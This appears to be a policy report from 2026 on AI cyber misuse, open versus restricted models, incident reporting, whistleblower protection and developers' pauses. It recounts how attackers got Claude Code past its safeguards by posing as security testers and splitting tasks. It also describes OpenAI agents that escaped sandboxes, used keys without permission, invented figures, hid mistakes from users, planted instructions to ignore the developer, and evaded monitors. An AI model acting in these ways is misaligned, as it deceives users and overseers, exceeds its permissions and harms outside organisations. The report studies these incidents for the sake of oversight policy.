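In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded against a few.

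The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, several per second. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

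Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In the report's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. An account that Anthropic identified on the tenth day would have had time for many such operations.

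Anthropic then improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect attacks earlier. The case is good evidence that a provider can recognise an attack from a pattern of use, but it does not show how many campaigns Anthropic missed. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. The attackers relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, so after the bans they could have kept their software and connected it to another company's model.

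Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 labels such as GTG-1002 for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The number could reflect more misuse, better detection or both.

### Dangerous features for approved users

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Defenders want this ability to fix flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI therefore released Astra widely but limited its advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, with plans to expand access later. The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

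The wider access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. Its Blue tier offers general-purpose models with fewer restrictions on defensive work, and its Red tier offers models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company verifies applicants' identities, requires them to sign legal statements, limits what they may do and monitors their use. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a device that makes an account harder to steal.

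OpenAI's own tests show how much each tier unlocks:

| Model and access | Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | Simulating an attack to test defences | Advanced requests, such as bypassing a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, ordinary access | 2.4% completed | 7.4% | Not reported |
| Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Not reported | Not reported | 95.0% |

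Approved users can therefore do much more with the model, which makes their accounts valuable to steal or misuse. Suppose 150 organisations each give 20 people access. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen or misused in a year, the chance that this happens to at least one of the 3,000 is about 95%.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that unauthorised access to a restricted model is a realistic concern. The company first gave the model to about a dozen partners, then to about 40 more organisations, and by June to 150 in more than 15 countries. According to the blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group also reached the model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. A provider that discovers such use can at least close the account.

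### Privacy, intermediaries and false refusals

Business customers often don't want their provider to store what they send, and OpenAI offers some of them Zero Data Retention, a promise not to do so. This protects medical records and trade secrets but leaves less evidence for investigators. Such promises also make it harder to detect an attack split into harmless-looking requests, because the provider has to connect those requests over time and has fewer records to work from.

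Technical choices create similar gaps. For Astra, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring of misaligned behaviour to customers' agents, and the monitor can pause or end a conversation. But customers can send some requests with nothing linking them to earlier ones. The monitor checks these requests individually and can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically. It also runs alongside the agent, so some harm may occur before it intervenes.

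Many people use a model through another company's app. The provider may then see traffic from thousands of users as coming from one customer, and banning that customer would cut off all of them. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person. The system card describes the identifier as optional, so a careless or dishonest company could leave it out.

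Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. SecureBio tested the biological safeguards and found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders also meet high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra's limits will prevent some useful defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some of these defenders may turn to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, where no provider can monitor their use.

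### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing a model's weights permanently removes many of the developer's options. The developer can release a safer version later, but people can keep using the old one.

| Measure | After publication |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Still possible, but the developer can't use later findings to fix existing copies |
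| Training the model to refuse | Users can often undo it |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Work only where whoever runs the model keeps them on |
| Customer checks and bans | Possible for companies that host the model, but not on private computers |
| Withdrawal | Impossible |
| Defences in society, such as fixing vulnerable software | Still possible |

Refusals provided little protection in recent tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In a joint British and American test, the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

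Testing before release matters more for an open model, because the developer can't add a safeguard to a copy on someone else's computer, as the provider of a closed model can when users reveal a danger it overlooked. The developer should therefore also test versions with the refusals removed and with extra training, to see what other people could turn the model into. Its tests can cover only the misuse it thinks of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the possibilities.

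Companies that host open models can replace some of the lost supervision. A model with 10¹² weights, at one byte each, needs the combined memory of at least 13 H100s, so many users will rent chips instead of buying them. The host can run classifiers and ban customers, and requiring customers to identify themselves when they rent compute would help it do so. But at $30,000 a chip, 13 H100s cost $390,000, which a well-funded criminal group could afford, and such a group could also use a smaller model.

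### The case for publishing

Openness benefits users, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or discontinue it. A hospital could use an open model without sending patients' records to an AI company.

Publishing a model's weights also allows much more outside scrutiny. Researchers can examine the model's activations, retrain it and repeat one another's tests to catch mistakes, all without the developer's permission. AISI's Model Transparency team does some research that requires access to weights. By contrast, readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic can't check most of its key evidence. Published weights still don't reveal the training data or how the developer uses its own models.

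Publishing models also reduces the power of a few companies to decide who may use important technology. A defender with a good open model doesn't need approval from OpenAI, which chooses which defenders receive Astra's advanced features and says it is taking steps to restrict access in high-risk jurisdictions. Honest organisations in those jurisdictions also need protection. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these decisions as well. Fortune reports that the company considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue.

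In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. The risk management researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

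Both arguments have force, and which is stronger depends on the model. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little danger and still brings the benefits of openness. But the first open model that could break into well-protected systems would give many attackers a new ability at once. Its developer could keep many of the benefits by delaying publication until maintainers had fixed most of the flaws the model could find.

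### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a closed model gives defenders a head start that lasts until an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones on its Capabilities Index by an average of four months. AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tests. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about as well on simulated network attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

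If the same lag applied to Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, open models would match it between early January and early April 2027. That could be too little time to fix the flaws that closed models find. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to identify more than 400 flaws in one popular operating system, each of which could give someone more control of a machine than they should have. If the system's maintainers fixed three a day, they would need more than four months. Users would then have to install the updates.

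The true lag could differ considerably from these estimates, for several reasons.

The average covers many skills, so a model can be four months behind overall and further behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate October finding that puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. An open model could also catch up on one dangerous skill while remaining behind on average.

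**Each score is uncertain.** Epoch scores the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Comparisons between models may be more precise than this range suggests if the same errors affect every model's score.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If Epoch's index understated the gap by as much, its estimate of four months would become nearly eight. But private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap.

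**Past lags don't predict the next one.** An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months, so the general gap appears to have grown slightly. The cyber gap has shrunk since 2025, when AISI measured it at six to ten months. AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

An open model's lag is also measured against an older closed model, which may no longer be the best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of AI ability, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Defenders with access to the newest closed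 model may therefore keep an advantage after an open model matches an older one. This advantage helps an organisation less if it hasn't fixed its old software, because an attacker may not need the best model to break in.

Price also affects the danger. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. More attempts help only if the model can succeed, and DeepSeek's model did not get as far as GLM-5.2 on AISI's main simulated network. But once a cheap model can occasionally complete an attack, its low success rate will offer much less protection.

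### Stolen weights

A developer whose model weights are stolen loses the same powers it would give up by publishing them. It can't monitor the stolen copy, strengthen its refusals or ban its users. Theft also has few of the benefits of openness, since outside researchers and defenders don't get the weights. If the developer doesn't notice the theft, nobody knows to prepare for its effects.

The average lag of open models offers no protection against theft. A thief could give attackers a head start over defenders by taking the newest model on the day its developer restricts it, or an unreleased checkpoint that no outside defender has used.

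OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company encrypts Astra's checkpoints. The system card adds that OpenAI limits who can reach the weights, restricts outgoing network traffic and watches for attempts to copy them. Restricting traffic can help because the weight files are large. A model with 10¹² weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A thief could send that out in about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes per second, but would need about 231 days at 0.1 megabytes per second, giving security staff far more time to notice.

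These limits won't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. Encryption protects stored files, but chips need unencrypted weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls the machines may be able to get them. A model could also steal the weights, since OpenAI's agents read stored secrets on the company's own infrastructure in July.

A developer that discovers that a model's weights have been stolen can warn the makers of vulnerable software and give more defenders full access to the model. It can also tell hosting companies how to recognise the stolen weights, but it can't stop a copy that runs on the thief's own chips.

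## Incident reports and warnings from staff

A developer can warn others about stolen weights only if somebody notices the theft and reports it. People also learn of many other failures only because someone speaks up. Tests and audits cover only what someone thought to check, and they examine only a sample of what happens. An auditor who samples a company's alerts will probably miss the single one that staff wrongly dismissed, but the engineer who dismissed it, or a colleague who disagreed with her, already knows about it.

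Regulators can learn about problems from companies' incident reports or from employees who think their company is hiding or ignoring a problem. California relies heavily on both. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

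### What counts as an incident

A reportable incident is an event that a company has to disclose to an authority. Suppose an agent escapes from its sandbox during a test and tries to enter a hospital's network. This could end in several ways:

- The agent deletes records, and a patient dies.
- It reads some files and leaves.
- The hospital's firewall blocks it, which makes the event a near miss.
- The developer's own monitor stops it before it leaves the company's network, which makes it a contained failure.

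The sandbox has the same weakness in all four cases. But if a rule defines incidents by serious harm, the company has to report the death and probably nothing else. If the rule covers any loss of control, the company must also report the theft of files and the near miss. The contained failure is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the company lost control when the agent left the sandbox or would have lost it only if the agent had left the network.

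A harm-based rule can also hide a trend. If a company's agents escape 100 times one year and 300 times the next, and one escape causes serious harm each year, the regulator receives one report a year. It can't tell that escapes have tripled, or that the company has become better at containing them. If an agent got past three safeguards before a fourth stopped it, the regulator would want to know about the three that failed, even if the company argued that containing the agent only showed its safeguards working.

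A duty to report all misbehaviour would produce too many reports to read, given how often Zhang's study for Transluce found agents evading monitoring. A workable rule might require an individual report whenever an agent crosses a boundary meant to contain it, and only total counts of lesser misbehaviour.

Incident totals can also mislead. If two companies each have 100 escapes, and one detects 90 while the other detects 20, the more careful company will look more than four times as dangerous. Regulators therefore need to know how much of its activity each company monitors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how incident information is triaged among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. It also concludes that the state still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

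### What companies have to report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and harm results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which kills or injures someone.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

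A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (Luskin, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). Near misses and contained failures can qualify only under the fourth heading. According to the state, even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

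New York uses a similar definition and a shorter deadline from January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet the AI Act's legal duty to report serious incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
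| To whom | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
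| What the public learns | An anonymised annual summary | Annual reports from the new office | No duty to publish individual reports |

Under California's statute, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and a note of whether it involved internal use. The Code asks for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which would help other developers more if they received it.

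Californians can also report incidents themselves, though the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review what they send. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. Until then, Californians have no official count of the incidents companies have reported under SB 53.

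The deadlines also depend on what counts as "discovery". OpenAI's responders saw an alert about the ExploitGym agents on 27 June, but OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. If the attack had been reportable in California and "discovery" meant the first alert, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If it meant the attribution, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, so a company that investigates slowly could report late without missing the deadline.

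### How long disclosure took in 2026

In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI's agents gained access to a government health insurance portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

Even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, a five-day deadline like the Code's for serious cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 5 September. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August. Only better monitoring, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew, when the government had no warning to check its records or change its passwords.

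Other cases took longer to reach the public. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered several incidents that it published on 16 September:

| What the model did | OpenAI discovered it | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the earnings figures it had failed to find | 25 May | 114 |
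| Uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it | 25 May | 114 |
| Wrote instructions to hide mistakes from the user | 9 July | 69 |
| Added unrelated instructions to its own task summaries | 9 August | 38 |

The uploads had gone unnoticed for months before that. Fried and Sabin (2026) date them to October and January in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

Outsiders sometimes disclosed an incident before the developer did. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had been active in the spring,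 and OpenAI officials had known about their activity. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* gives the company's explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had made it public.

OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that the company had signed the EU's Code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The objection is fair, but the Code may not have required a report in this case, because thousands of posts on a dormant wiki may not amount to serious harm or a serious breach. Even so, the posts showed agents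 using outside websites without permission weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the public record is far from complete. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by 16 November but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these figures, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' behaviour and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The unpublished cases could include minor ones, or ones OpenAI was still investigating. But if the complaint is right, OpenAI had published only about a third of the cases.

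Prompt reports can also leave out important facts. OpenAI says a person was reviewing the alert about the 20 September escape within minutes. California alleges that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Both accounts may be true, because reviewing an alert doesn't stop a run. An incident report should therefore give both the time someone noticed the activity and the time it ended.

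### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the six incidents of 16 September together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will handle such cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. Safety and alignment teams investigate it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will take up to six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure, and up to 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The third track, for large investigations, has no fixed deadline, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them.

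The framework covers much more than SB 53 does, since a model that hides a mistake can qualify even if nobody is injured. OpenAI also intends to publish cases before it has fully corrected the behaviour, which lets other developers look for it in their own models sooner. Researchers can learn from unusual details in these cases, such as a model's summaries that contained instructions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

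OpenAI warns against treating the six reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave, and they don't reflect the full range or severity of incidents that the framework covers. The company decides which cases to publish, and the most serious are likely to take longest to publish. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident would have been a large investigation. OpenAI has good reason to withhold details while another company still has a weakness to fix, but it could avoid most of the danger by privately warning that company and a regulator at once.

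The framework is voluntary. In August, OpenAI also called for changes to SB 53, including a duty to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Large developers currently have to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53*), but they largely choose the methods. A monitoring duty would matter because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In November, the Governor of California released recommendations that included broader incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would still have to write a definition that covers near misses.

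### What the law protects when staff speak up

SB 53 protects employees who report safety concerns if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

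Luskin criticises SB 53's definition of a covered employee because it excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and staff whose work doesn't directly concern these risks. A contractor who grades training tasks might be the first to notice that agents are hiding their work from monitors, but the law would not protect her if she reported it. Luskin also expects the law's many conditions to make litigation slow and expensive, and notes that the law provides no compensatory or punitive damages. Someone who fears losing a well-paid job could therefore reasonably decide not to report a concern.

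Dangerous conduct may also be lawful. Suppose a company halves its monitoring just before a large training run, and its published safety framework allows this. An employee who objects has no violation to report, so to qualify for protection she needs reasonable grounds to believe that the change creates a substantial danger of a disaster that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. She may know only that the company cut its monitoring, while another team has the evidence about what the model can do.

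EU law protects more people. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect a whistleblower who goes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The directive covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules even if it isn't strictly unlawful, but not dangers that no EU rule addresses. It is also of limited use to people who work outside the EU, such as engineers in San Francisco.

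The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect contractors too. It would cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department took too long to decide. The bill would close much of the gap for dangerous but lawful conduct, and it does not include California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

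Employees also sign confidentiality agreements, which companies need to protect model weights and trade secrets. In 2024, OpenAI dropped exit terms under which departing employees could lose vested shares for criticising the company. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The law doesn't protect every conversation about safety, so an employee who talks to a journalist or an outside researcher may still breach her contract. She may not know in advance whether a court would consider her disclosure protected.

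### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Both sides agree that the dismissals happened but dispute the reason.

OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denies punishing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not identify any message or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. His posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI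 safety researchers* (2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

The public evidence can't settle the dispute. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, and Korbak's job of talking to METR didn't entitle him to share everything he knew. But OpenAI could have told each researcher privately which rule he or she had broken without revealing any secrets to the public, and Korbak and Balesni say it did not. An independent investigator could compare the messages with the company's rules and with what it had authorised METR to see.

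OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. The policy would cover Korbak's internal warnings if he raised them as he says he did, but it doesn't settle whether he shared something with METR that he shouldn't have. SB 53 could protect a researcher who warns a manager or the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but METR is a private organisation and isn't among the recipients the law lists. A researcher can therefore lack legal protection when she warns evaluators her own company has invited in.

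Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking openly. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what they may safely say, which is a serious problem for evaluators who depend on interviews with staff. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers warned that this was already happening. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

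Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The agreement of 16 November gave METR new work, which counts against this. But all three researchers regard the terms of that programme as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Under one term, quoted in a post by thezvi, Apollo Research can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

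### Confidential reporting in aviation

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System to learn about mistakes that people would otherwise hide. American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn from the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine her or suspend her licence. The system has received more than two million reports, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt.

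AI companies could use something similar for near misses, but they would find it much harder to keep reports anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so a report without names could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and perhaps a dozen people know about a particular failed run. An employer that read about agents sharing an improvised message board would quickly work out which team the report came from.

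AI researchers would also have less incentive than pilots to report incidents. Reporting helps protect a pilot from losing her licence to the regulator. An AI researcher has no licence to lose and mainly fears her employer, so a regulator's promise not to punish her would do little good without strong employment law. Published details of an AI incident could also help attackers escape from the same kind of sandbox, whereas a report of two planes passing too close doesn't give anyone a new way to cause harm.

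Aviation supplements voluntary reports with investigations. The Aviation Safety Reporting System offers no protection for crimes or accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board has legal powers to obtain evidence when it investigates accidents. A confidential reporting scheme for AI would need a similar investigator for serious incidents, because a company that knowingly took a dangerous risk would have little reason to report itself.

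## Powers to stop, restrict and punish

An investigator can establish what a company did wrong without being able to make it stop. Turning observation into control requires a trigger stated in advance, a person entitled to decide, a decision that binds the company, and a means of enforcing it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders could have ended the ExploitGym run, but they judged that it did not need to stop. If a rule had required them to end any run in which agents communicated without permission, they would have needed a reason to let it continue.

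Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test in *Who Can Say No?*. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action in time to change the outcome. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices reach a level set in advance, so nobody has to write the rule during a panic. They also argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

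### Thresholds and promises to halt

Companies wrote the first triggers themselves, in published safety frameworks that explain which dangerous abilities the companies test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine companies gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

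OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of model capability. A model at the High level could significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

These policies supply the first two links of the chain by stating a trigger and saying who will judge whether a model has reached it. But the same company designs the tests, decides whether its safeguards are good enough and can rewrite the policy. Eleven days after OpenAI first said its Astra model might be Critical, it announced it would revise the framework. OpenAI said it wanted to cover training and deployment together, which may well make the policy stricter, but nobody outside the company had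 to approve the change.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its pledge to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them.

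The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a pause by one company does not slow the others. But the trigger for a pause now depends on how well competitors are doing as well as on how dangerous the model is. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Unless Anthropic regards a few months as a significant lead, its policy will seldom call for a pause.

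Shared thresholds would reduce this problem. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

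OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, because those figures come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.

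### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety until the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It then did so several times, and Anthropic announced a delay in November.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Until each workload met new controls | The Hugging Face incident |
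| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To secure its research environments and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
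| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still on hold in mid-November | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | To protect the weights and improve alignment |

The August pauses were partial. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the pauses still delayed frontier research, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

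OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best example of a company framework working as intended. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity, and it stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, 25 days after it had acted. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily" told the administration of its plan to delay the release. OpenAI did not have to tell any authority, and none could have required the delay if the company had decided against it.

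OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October, after having teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their research environments. According to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, and says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

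OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had published the results of an earlier review the day before. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to repair and when to start again.

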